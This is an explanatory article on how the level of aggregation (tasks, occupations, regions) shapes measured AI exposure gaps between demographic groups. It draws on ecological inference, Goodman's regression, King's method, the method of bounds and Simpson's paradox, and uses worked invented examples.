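# How the level of aggregation changes measured AI impact across demographic groups

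## How do researchers measure which groups AI affects?

Research on AI exposure, a branch of labour economics, estimates how much AI could change different kinds of work. Exposure is the degree to which AI could speed up or perform a job's tasks, or to which people already use it for them. It doesn't measure whether the worker gains or loses. The results are usually reported to the public as statements about groups. For example, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimates that 4.7% of women's employment worldwide is in the most exposed category of occupations, compared with 2.4% of men's.

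The researchers scored tasks, combined the task scores into a score for each occupation, and then worked out how many women and how many men held each occupation. They did not measure those women and men individually. Most published figures on AI and demographic groups come from a similar process. Each step replaces differing values with an average, and the level of aggregation (the size of the units being averaged over) can create, close or reverse a gap between two groups.

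### Tasks and occupation codes

Researchers start from the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, and that a technology may transform some of them but not others. Most studies take their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. The tasks are quite specific. For example, one task of a casino's cage workers is to cash cheques and process credit card advances for patrons. A task counts as "core" if it has a relevance rating of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0. All others are "supplemental".

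The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC), the American federal standard, assigns every worker to one of 867 detailed occupations. These combine into 459 broad occupations, then 98 minor groups, then 23 major groups. According to the *SOC User Guide*, the first two digits of the six-digit code give the major group, the third the minor group, the next two the broad occupation and the last the detailed occupation. Chief executives, for example, are 11-1011, within the minor group of top executives (11-1000) and the major group of management (11-0000). O\*NET splits some SOC occupations further and has data on 923 occupations.

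Most international comparisons use the ILO's International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose current version is ISCO-08. According to TSO Shop's *International standard classification of occupations 2008*, it has 10 major groups, divided into 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups. Gmyrek and colleagues found its task descriptions too sparse for their purpose, so they worked first with Poland's national classification, which has about ten times as many tasks, and then transferred the scores to ISCO-08.

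Applying American scores to another country requires a crosswalk, a table that matches occupation codes in one system to codes in another. The matches are often imperfect. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Danish study in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could examine only occupations whose American and international codes matched cleanly.

### Scoring a task

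The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their rubric concerns a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Could the model cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about? The answer is one of four labels:

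- E0, no exposure: the model cannot save that much time, or the work would get worse. Tasks that need hands or a great deal of personal contact belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone is enough, as with translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through further software: the model alone is not enough, but a tool built on top of it could be, for instance one that searches a company's internal records.
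- E3, exposure through images: the saving depends on a system that can also read or create pictures.

The researchers merged E3 into E2 for analysis. In their preferred measure, β, an E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The half credit reflects the extra investment that the missing software would require. They also report a lower bound, α, which gives E2 tasks no credit, and an upper bound, ζ, which gives them full credit.

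Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each applied the rubric, and their labels matched about two-thirds of the time. The annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, a weakness that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. The imagined model was also limited by present standards because it could read only 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it.

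### From task scores to a group's score

An occupation's score is a weighted sum of its task scores. Write $\beta_{k,i}$ for the score of task $i$ in occupation $k$, and $w_{k,i}$ for the weight of that task, with the weights in each occupation adding up to 1. Then

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. This roughly approximates how much each task matters, but they admit that it produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, instead weight each task by its estimated share of working time, which they derive from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers perform it.

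The step from occupations to people has the same form. If $s_{g,k}$ is the share of group $g$ employed in occupation $k$, the group's score is

$$E_g = \sum_k s_{g,k}\,\varepsilon_k$$

Eloundou and colleagues use this kind of employment-weighted average for industries, and it works equally well for women, graduates or the residents of a city.

Take an invented town with two occupations, clerks and electricians, each with two core tasks and one supplemental task.

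| Occupation | Task | Weight | Label | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Answer customers' e-mails | 0.4 | E1 | 1 |
| Clerk | Look up orders in the firm's records | 0.4 | E2 | 0.5 |
| Clerk | Hand over parcels at the counter | 0.2 | E0 | 0 |
| Electrician | Install wiring | 0.4 | E0 | 0 |
| Electrician | Test circuits on site | 0.4 | E0 | 0 |
| Electrician | Write estimates | 0.2 | E1 | 1 |

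The clerks' score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. It would be 0.4 if the E2 task received no credit and 0.8 if it received full credit. The electricians' score is 0.2. Suppose 80% of the town's working women are clerks and 20% are electricians, while 30% of the men are clerks and 70% are electricians. The women's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, and the men's is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

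The gap of 0.20 is entirely a between-occupation difference, which arises because women and men hold different jobs. The method gives every clerk 0.6 regardless of what that clerk does, so it cannot detect differences within an occupation. If the female clerks answered the e-mails and the male clerks stood at the counter, the gap would still be 0.20.

The best-known figure in the field also comes from measuring occupations rather than people. Eloundou and colleagues calculated that 80% of American workers belong to an occupation in which at least 10% of the listed tasks are exposed. They summarize this as a finding about individual workers, writing that around 80% could see at least 10% of their tasks affected.

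### Capability, usage and workers' own reports

The formulas work with any task score, and researchers get their scores from different kinds of evidence. Capability measures, such as the rubric above and the ILO's index, describe what AI could do. An older capability measure, the AI Occupational Exposure index of Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, starts from human abilities instead of tasks. It links advances in AI to the abilities that O\*NET records for each occupation, and aggregates from there. When Eloundou and colleagues compared their own scores with this index, holding several other indices constant, they mostly found no correlation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which reports results with both, notes that putting two indices on a common scale does not make them cover the same range of technology. Capability scores also become outdated. Lund and colleagues cite a replication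 by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed 3.6-fold.

Usage measures are based on recorded use of a particular AI product. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory matched anonymised conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to O\*NET tasks, and other researchers have done something similar with Microsoft's Copilot. Mouchel and colleagues explain how the Claude logs are turned into scores. A task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 recorded work uses and a score of at least 0.5 from Eloundou and colleagues. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores where people hand the task over to Claude and lower scores where they work on it together. Only 7.6% of the tasks they could match scored above zero. Because of the second condition, a task that the 2023 rubric labelled E0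 scores zero however often people use Claude for it, so this measure is not independent of the capability measure that researchers often check against it. The logs also cover one company's users, who are not a sample of the workforce.

Worker reports come from surveys, the simplest of which ask people whether they use AI. By early 2026, 36% of workers in the UK and 43% in the US said they used generative AI at work, according to figures from Alexander Bick and colleagues cited in *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026). Other surveys ask about the work itself. Gmyrek and colleagues had 1,640 employed people in Poland judge how far AI could automate tasks from their own occupational group. Henseke and colleagues measured exposure for individual jobs, using the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities. They had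 language models rate the exposure of each activity, then weighted those ratings by each worker's answers. Two people with the same job title can therefore get different scores, which is impossible with the occupation formula. This method is limited by the survey's size and frequency, since the 2023–24 wave has complete task data for 5,784 workers and the survey runs only about every five years.

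### Where the choice of grouping enters

Somebody has to choose a grouping at seven points in all this.

- Tasks: where does one end and the next begin? Casino cage workers and online merchants share the O\*NET activity of executing financial transactions, but Eloundou and colleagues note that the cage workers would do it in person and the merchants entirely on a computer.
- Jobs: a score can belong to the individual worker or to the occupation code. Often the data settle the matter. The UK's Labour Force Survey records no tasks, so Henseke and colleagues had to give each of 279,709 employees the average of one of 89 occupation groups.
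- Occupations: the same American worker is in one of 867 categories or one of 23, depending on the level of the SOC.
- Demographic groups: an analyst may compare women with men, or look at a single cell of a table, such as women aged 22 to 25 in customer service. Smaller cells hold fewer people, and their figures are noisier.
- Place: in high-income countries Gmyrek and colleagues put 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's in the most exposed category, a much wider gap than the worldwide one.
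- Period: task scores, task weights and employment shares may each date from a different year. Eloundou and colleagues combined 2023 judgements with employment data from 2020 and 2021, and the latest release of O\*NET alone changed the task ratings of 205 occupations.
- The population observed: the government data behind the American scores mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy and largely miss the self-employed. A chatbot's logs cover its customers.

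### What exposure leaves out

Exposure, adoption and employment outcome are separate quantities. The clerks' score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of clerks will lose their jobs, or that AI will take over 60% of their work. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. Adoption depends on cost, regulation, trust and the habits of firms. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes capability scores, which concern what workers could do with AI, from realised use, which is what they actually do with it.

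Measuring adoption is also not enough to determine AI's effect on workers. Humlum and Vestergaard's work, as summarised by Henseke and colleagues, suggests that chatbots can spread rapidly through workplaces without a detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours. The kind of task matters too. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey of job postings in 39 countries, which separates automation that raises the expertise a job requires from automation that lowers it. Only automation that lowers the required expertise predicted stagnant wages and job losses, and ordinary exposure scores do not distinguish between the two types.

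A list of tasks may also be a poor description of a job. Much of what makes somebody good at a job may not appear on any list, and some tasks cannot begin until others are finished. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks does not accurately represent how most work gets done.

A group can have a high exposure score without being vulnerable. Sam Manning and colleagues considered exposure alongside workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move. They found that American workers in more exposed occupations tended to be better placed to adapt, although some had both high exposure and a low capacity to adapt.

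## What can occupation averages tell us about individual workers?

An occupation-level score is the same for every clerk, so using it to make a claim about female clerks or young clerks means guessing about individuals from group data. Statisticians call this ecological inference. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) explains that the term comes from the habit of calling statistics about areas and other surroundings "ecological" data. Much of the theory comes from the study of elections, because ballots are secret and researchers have only the totals for each precinct (a small voting area), with no record of how any individual voted. Occupations play the role of precincts in research on AI exposure.

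William Ogburn and Inez Goltra ran into the problem in 1919 when they tried to work out how newly enfranchised women in Portland, Oregon, had voted in referendums. King illustrates their difficulty with two hypothetical precincts of equal size. In one, 40% of the voters are women and 40% of all voters oppose a measure. In the other, both figures are 60%. Opposition is higher in the precinct with more women, but these totals could arise either because every woman voted against the measure and every man for it, or because men opposed it at four times the rate of women. With 100 voters in each precinct, the second case would mean that 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women across both precincts voted against it.

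### Robinson's correlations

The problem became widely known in 1950, when the sociologist William Robinson published *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. He used 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over to calculate how strongly illiteracy was associated with race and with foreign birth at three levels: individuals, the 48 states and the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

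| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the state and regional correlations have the right sign but are roughly four to five times too large. For birthplace they have the wrong sign. In Robinson's counts, 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, yet the regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data for birthplace. The corrected state correlation is −0.46, which is still negative.)

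To explain why regional and individual correlations can disagree, Robinson made a table for each region that counted people by race (Black or white) and literacy. The regional correlation depends only on the row and column totals, such as the number of Black people and the number of illiterate people. The individual correlation depends on the cells inside the tables, such as the number of Black people who were illiterate. Many different cell counts fit the same totals. Robinson concluded that nobody should use correlations between areas as substitutes for correlations between people.

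Some later statisticians consider that too strict. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) point out that conclusions from aggregate data are sometimes correct, and give the example of George Wallace, the segregationist candidate in the 1968 US presidential election. In South Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave Wallace fewer votes, which correctly suggests that Black voters did not support him. In North Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave him more votes, so the same reasoning would wrongly suggest that Black voters did support him. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters across the former Confederate states reported voting for him. His votes came from white people, who supported him more in the counties where more Black people lived.

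### Splitting the covariance

The reason that the two levels can disagree is easiest to see with covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, which always has the same sign as their correlation. Let $X$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let $Y$ be a worker's exposure, and let $A$ be the worker's occupation. Write $\bar X_A$ for the share of women in an occupation and $\bar Y_A$ for its average exposure. Then

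$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X_A,\bar Y_A)}_{\text{between occupations}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y\mid A)\right]}_{\text{within occupations}}$$

The between-occupation part requires only averages. The within-occupation part compares women and men in the same occupation, so replacing individual values with the occupation's average removes it. If the two parts have opposite signs and the within-occupation part is larger, the gap between women and men calculated from averages has the wrong sign.

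In the birthplace and literacy example, immigrants tended to settle where the native population was more literate, so the between-area part of the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was negative. The correlation across individuals was positive, so the within-area part must have been positive and larger.

Robinson wrote the same relationship in terms of correlations:

$$r_e=\frac{r-\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

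Here $r_e$ is the correlation between areas, $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, and $r_w$ is the average correlation within areas. The terms $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area. Merging states into regions weakens the clustering, which makes the denominator smaller. It also raises the average correlation within areas, which works in the opposite direction, but Robinson found that the change in clustering has a considerably larger effect, so his correlations grew as the areas got larger.

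### Clerks and technicians

Now take an invented firm with 100 clerks and 100 technicians, where somebody has measured every worker's exposure individually.

| Occupation | Women | Men | Women's exposure | Men's exposure | Occupation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Technicians | 20 | 80 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

The women's true average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. The men's is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, so men are slightly more exposed.

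An analyst who has only the occupation averages would assign 0.64 to every clerk and 0.46 to every technician. The women's average would then be 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.604, and the men's would be 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.496. Women would appear more exposed than men by 0.108, although they are actually less exposed by 0.02.

The covariance split explains the whole error. The between-occupation part is 0.027 and the within-occupation part is −0.032, which add up to −0.005. Dividing by 0.25, the variance of $X$ when half the workers are women, gives the corresponding gaps between the two averages: 0.108 between occupations and −0.128 within them, for a total of −0.02. The analyst had information only about the between-occupation gap.

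The reversal comes entirely from replacing individual workers' exposure with occupation averages. It isn't Simpson's paradox, because women are less exposed than men in both occupations and also overall. The example assumes that each occupation's score equals the true average for its workers. Real scores built from O\*NET average over a standard list of tasks, and could also be wrong about the occupation.

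Voting researchers use the term "neighborhood model" for assigning everyone the average of their unit. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, introduced it for precincts, reasoning that neighbors tend to have similar incomes, education, housing and political opinions. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, derive the model's exact error. The estimated gap is correct if and only if the within-unit covariance is zero on average. For exposure, this requires women and men in the same occupation to have equal exposure, or the differences to cancel out across occupations.

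King objects that the assumption depends on where the boundaries are drawn. If it holds for one set of precincts, it will almost never hold once they are regrouped. The same applies to occupation codes. If women and men were equally exposed within every detailed occupation, they would generally not be equally exposed within broad occupations, because they are spread differently across the detailed occupations inside each one.

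### How far the totals limit the answer

Some conclusions require no assumptions. In 1953 Duncan and Davis pointed out that the totals for a unit rule out many possible values for the groups inside it. Their "method of bounds" gives the highest and lowest rates that the totals allow.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 workers in an occupation use AI, and that 40 of the 100 are women. All 30 users could be women, in which case 75% of the women use AI. All 30 could also be among the 60 men, in which case none of the women do. The rate among women is therefore between 0 and 75%, which is hardly informative. If 90 of the 100 workers are women, at most 10 of the users can be men, so at least 20 must be women. The rate among women is then between 22% (20 out of 90) and 33% (30 out of 90). In general, if a share $y$ of the occupation uses AI and a share $x$ of its workers are women, the women's rate $y_w$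 satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{y-(1-x)}{x}\right)\ \le\ y_w\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{y}{x}\right)$$

An occupation's average puts tight bounds on the rate for a group that makes up nearly all of its workers, but the bounds are useless for a small minority. In the occupation with 90 women and 10 men, the rate among the men could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The method also works for averages if the score has a known minimum and maximum. In the invented firm, with exposure running from 0 to 1, the female clerks' average must be between 0.55 and 0.80, while the female technicians' could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Combining the two occupations puts women's exposure between 0.44 and 0.84 and men's between 0.26 and 0.66. Men's exposure could therefore be up to 0.22 higher than women's, or women's up to 0.58 higher than men's. The bounds always contain the true gap, but here they don't show which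 group is more exposed. Elzayn and colleagues note that the interval is often wide in practice.

They also prove that the neighborhood model's estimate always falls inside the bounds. Exposure researchers therefore need information about individuals to show that a gap based on occupation averages is wrong, because they can never detect the error from the averages alone, however large it is.

### Goodman's regression

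Leo Goodman proposed a different approach, also in 1953, which uses the variation between units. It starts from an identity. If $b_w$ and $b_m$ are the average exposures of women and men in an occupation, and $x$ is the share of women, then the occupation's average is

$$y=b_w\,x+b_m\,(1-x)$$

Each occupation gives one such equation with two unknowns. Goodman solved this by assuming that $b_w$ and $b_m$ are the same in every occupation, apart from random variation. The analyst can then plot each occupation's average against its share of women, fit a straight line, and extend it to an imaginary occupation with only women and another with only men.

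In the invented firm, the line runs through 0.46 at 20% women and 0.64 at 80% women. Extending it to 100% and 0% women gives 0.70 for women and 0.40 for men. The resulting gap of 0.30 is even further from the true gap than the one from occupation averages.

| Method | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Occupation averages | 0.604 | 0.496 | +0.108 |
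| Goodman's regression | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Method of bounds | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.66 | −0.22 to +0.58 |

Freedman and colleagues call Goodman's premise the constancy assumption. It fails in the firm because female clerks have an exposure of 0.6 and female technicians 0.3. It's also hard to believe for real occupations, because it would mean that a female software developer and a female cleaner have the same expected exposure, and that occupations differ systematically only because of their mix of men and women. The neighborhood model makes the opposite assumption, that occupation matters and sex doesn't. Elzayn and colleagues show that whenever there is a real gap between the groups, at least one of the two methods, and possibly both, gives the wrong answer.

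Goodman's regression has performed poorly in court. Freedman and colleagues studied it while working for the law firm that defended Los Angeles County in a voting rights suit. The plaintiffs had used it to argue that Hispanic and non-Hispanic people voted differently. In one contest, the regression estimated that 231% of Hispanic voters supported a candidate. King reports that most of an expert witness's estimates in a similar Ohio case exceeded 100%, including an estimate that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had chosen the Democrat.

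Plausible estimates may be just as inaccurate as impossible ones, which at least alert the analyst that something is wrong. Freedman and colleagues checked the regression against party registration, which public records break down by ethnic group. In Los Angeles, 66.8% of registered Hispanic voters were Democrats, compared with 53.5% of other registered voters. The regression estimated 80.5% and 50.1%, more than doubling the gap, while the neighborhood model estimated 61.0% and 54.5%, halving it.

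The regression went wrong because Hispanic voters' party registration varied with where they lived. The share registered as Democrats rose from about 54% in precincts with few Hispanic voters to 90% in heavily Hispanic ones. Ansolabehere and Rivers show in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that the regression will tend to exaggerate the difference between groups when a group is more united where it is more concentrated and the groups differ more in more homogeneous areas.

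### King's method and its critics

King set out to combine the certainty of the bounds with the statistical information in the regression. His method applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so it is better suited to the share of workers who use AI than to an exposure score.

Take again the occupation in which 40% of workers are women and 30% of workers use AI. The women's rate $w$ and the men's rate $m$ are unknown, but they must satisfy $0.4w+0.6m=0.3$. On a graph of $w$ against $m$, the possible pairs form a line segment that runs from 75% of women and no men to no women and 50% of men. Every occupation has its own segment. King assumes that the true pairs for all units (here, occupations) come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%, and estimates the distribution that best fits all the segments together. The part of the distribution that lies along an occupation's segment then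 gives the likely values for that occupation, with a measure of uncertainty. The estimates always stay within the possible range, and the analyst gets figures for each occupation as well as the overall average.

King tested the method on data where the true figures were known. Louisiana records turnout by race, and his estimates of Black turnout were close to the real figures in most of its 3,262 precincts. He also reported accurate estimates of poverty among women and men in South Carolina, based on data from 3,187 small areas. Existing methods gave badly biased estimates from the same data. He claimed that the method usually gives accurate answers even when aggregation makes other methods fail, but he accepted that no method can work on every dataset and that users need diagnostic checks and knowledge of the subject.

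Critics thought King's claims went much too far. Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested his method on data with known answers in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), a review that first appeared in 1998. The results were far from the truth and similar to those of Goodman's regression, while the neighborhood model did better. The reviewers also found the method's diagnostics unreliable. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that they had misrepresented or misunderstood the earlier literature, his approach and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), Freedman, Klein and colleagues granted that the method works on some datasets, but argued that the diagnostics do not separate the likely successes from the likely failures, which matters a great deal when the true answer is unknown.

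Later work supports the critics on the main theoretical point. Kuriwaki and McCartan rewrite King's model and show that it has the same form as Goodman's regression and depends on the same assumption, that a group's outcome in a unit is unrelated to the group's share of that unit or to the unit's size. King adds a specific distribution for the deviations from the line. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) similarly explains that Goodman's regression does not assume a particular distribution, whereas King's assumption makes it possible to estimate each unit separately and to respect the bounds. These advantages do not address the bias that arises when female-dominated occupations differ from others in ways that affect the exposure of everyone in them.

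Analysts can weaken the assumption by controlling for other characteristics of the units. It then has to hold only among units that share those characteristics, such as occupations with similar educational requirements. But some controls leave very little variation to estimate from. For example, Kuriwaki and McCartan consider adjusting the 1968 election data for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. This would make the assumption more plausible, but the 1860 share predicts a county's Black population too closely. An analyst who controlled for everything that distinguishes female-dominated occupations would have the same problem.

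Estimating a gender gap requires less extrapolation from occupation data than from geographic data, because occupations vary far more in their share of women. Most neighbourhoods have about as many women as men, so a line fitted to geographic data must be extended far beyond the data. But the wider variation among occupations doesn't make the constancy assumption more believable. Even on election data, where these methods have been refined for decades, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that all of them tended to overestimate racial differences in voting, although controls could reduce the error.

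### When the direction of the difference is known

Several recent methods give a range instead of a single estimate, and are designed to make that range narrower than the one from Duncan and Davis's method. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* reports bounds that allow a group's outcome to change steadily with the group's share of the unit, which Goodman's assumption forbids. Its evidence comes from 8,430 datasets with known answers, compared with about a dozen in earlier evaluations.

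Elzayn and colleagues narrow the range by using the direction of the difference between groups within an occupation, without its size. In the invented firm, suppose the analyst learns that women are, on average, less exposed than men in the same occupation, but not by how much. The true gap must then be between −0.22 and +0.108, the gap calculated from occupation averages. If women were instead more exposed than men in the same occupation, the true gap would be between +0.108 and +0.58. A published gap based on occupation averages can likewise be read as an upper or lower limit, provided that the averages are accurate and the direction of the within-occupation difference is known.

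Sometimes researchers don't know the direction of either effect but have reason to think the two reinforce each other. Elzayn and colleagues used this idea to compare Covid-19 vaccination among American Democrats and Republicans, with data from 3,115 counties. They expected Republicans to be less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and people of either party to be less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. Individual records for about a million people supported both expectations. The estimated vaccination rates were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The range for the gap between the parties was about two-thirds narrower than under the method of bounds, and it excluded zero.

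The same assumption would fail badly in the firm. Women there are less exposed than men in the same occupation, but workers of both sexes are more exposed in the occupation where most workers are women. These effects oppose each other, so an analyst who assumed they reinforced each other would put the gap between +0.108 and +0.30 and be wrongly confident that it is positive.

Evidence about individuals is therefore necessary, but it doesn't have to cover the whole workforce. Elzayn and colleagues point out that a sample may be enough to establish a direction even when it is too small or unrepresentative to measure the gap. The British Skills and Employment Surveys, which record the tasks of a few thousand workers, could provide such a sample for exposure.

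## When should the figures be split by occupation, and when not?

Complete records on every worker would remove the need for ecological inference, but an analyst would still have to choose between comparing all women with all men and comparing only women and men in the same occupation. The two comparisons can give opposite results.

Take an invented company with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and a full record of who lost their job during a year.

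| Occupation | Women | Women who lost their job | Men | Men who lost their job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Technicians | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 68 (6.8%) | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) |

Men fare worse than women among the clerks and among the technicians, but women fare worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. All six percentages in the table are correct, and readers don't have to infer anything about individuals from them, as they would from Robinson's correlations between regional averages.

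Simpson's paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. According to Pearl (2013), *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported around 1900 that associations can disappear in this way, and Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published the first full reversal in 1934.

### Where the reversal comes from

Like its exposure score, a group's overall rate of job loss is an average weighted by the shares $s_{g,k}$ of the group in each occupation. Here, though, the rate $r_{g,k}$ can differ between women and men in the same occupation:

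$$R_g=\sum_k s_{g,k}\,r_{g,k}$$

For women this is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%, and for men it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3% = 4.4%. The women's average leans heavily on the risky occupation and the men's on the safe one. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k s_{w,k}\,r_{m,k}$, the rate women would have if they kept their occupations but faced men's risks, splits the gap in two:

$$R_w-R_m=\underbrace{\sum_k s_{w,k}\,(r_{w,k}-r_{m,k})}_{\text{within occupations}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (s_{w,k}-s_{m,k})\,r_{m,k}}_{\text{between occupations}}$$

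The within-occupation part is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.8 percentage points, and the between-occupation part is 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = +4.2 points, which together give the observed gap of +2.4 points. If women and men were spread across the occupations in the same proportions, the between-occupation part would be zero and the gap would be negative, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights. Gaps in occupation-level exposure scores cannot show this reversal, because their within-occupation part is always zero.

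Unequal weights are necessary but not sufficient for a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) points out that a group's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest occupational rates. Women's overall rate must therefore be between 2% and 8% and men's between 3% and 10%, and the order can change only because these ranges overlap. The weights must also differ enough. If 20% of men are clerks, women's overall rate is higher than men's only if more than 40% of women are clerks.

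Simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables contain a reversal. That is little reassurance for labour statistics, because women and men hold different jobs and the jobs carry different risks. Aggregation can also cause milder distortions without a reversal, as when growth in some occupations masks falling employment among young workers in others.

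### The Berkeley admissions case

In the classic example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study in autumn 1973. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, calculated that 277 fewer women got in than if the rates had been equal. They then looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men.

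Women had applied to departments that turned most people away. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English, for example, and 2% in mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues calculated that the departments would have admitted 1,433 women if each had accepted women at its overall rate. They actually admitted 1,493, a small but statistically significant difference in women's favour.

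Some Berkeley departments admitted men at higher rates, so the case doesn't meet the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, which requires a reversal in every subgroup. Early Covid-19 data do meet it, because Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower one in every age group. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) also found that the lawsuit against Berkeley described in many retellings never took place.

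### The same numbers can need different treatment

Whether to split the figures by occupation depends on what caused what. Pearl argues that no amount of data can show which figures to use, and that the split figures are not always better just because they are finer.

Suppose the job-loss table compared workers with and without an AI assistant instead of women and men. Among clerks, 8% of those with the assistant and 10% of those without it lost their jobs. Among technicians, the rates were 2% and 3%. Across both occupations, they were 6.8% and 4.4%. The assistant appears to protect jobs within each occupation but endanger them overall.

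In one version of the story, the company gave the assistant mostly to clerks, whose jobs were already less secure. Occupation is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both who has the assistant and who loses their job. The analyst should split the figures by occupation, and doing so shows that the assistant protects jobs.

In another version, the company handed out assistants by lottery and then moved most of the winners into clerical work. Occupation is now a mediator, a step through which the assistant affects job loss. Comparing clerks only with clerks would leave out the harm done by the move, so the combined figures are right, and the assistant raises the risk of job loss by 2.4 points.

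The numbers are identical in both versions, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this point with a medical and an agricultural example in 1981, although they avoided causal language. Pearl supplies a rule for the choice, the back-door criterion. To estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$, an analyst should split the data by $Z$ if two conditions hold:

1. $Z$ is not a consequence of $X$.
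2. Splitting by $Z$ blocks every route between $X$ and $Y$ that begins with a cause of $X$.

Occupation meets both conditions in the first version of the story and fails the first condition in the second.

Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, dispute Pearl's explanation of why the reversal seems paradoxical. They point out that the same reversal can occur when somebody pours two bags of coloured marbles into one box. People find that surprising too, although nothing about it is causal. The objection doesn't provide another way of choosing between the figures, which they deliberately treat as a separate question.

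Comparisons over time can violate the first condition without anybody noticing. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, yet it fell within every group of students with the same school grade, from A+ to C. Schools had begun to grade more generously, so the best B students became A− students and lowered the average of both groups. If AI changes who works in an occupation, trends within that occupation could mislead in the same way.

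### Occupation as a step between sex and job loss

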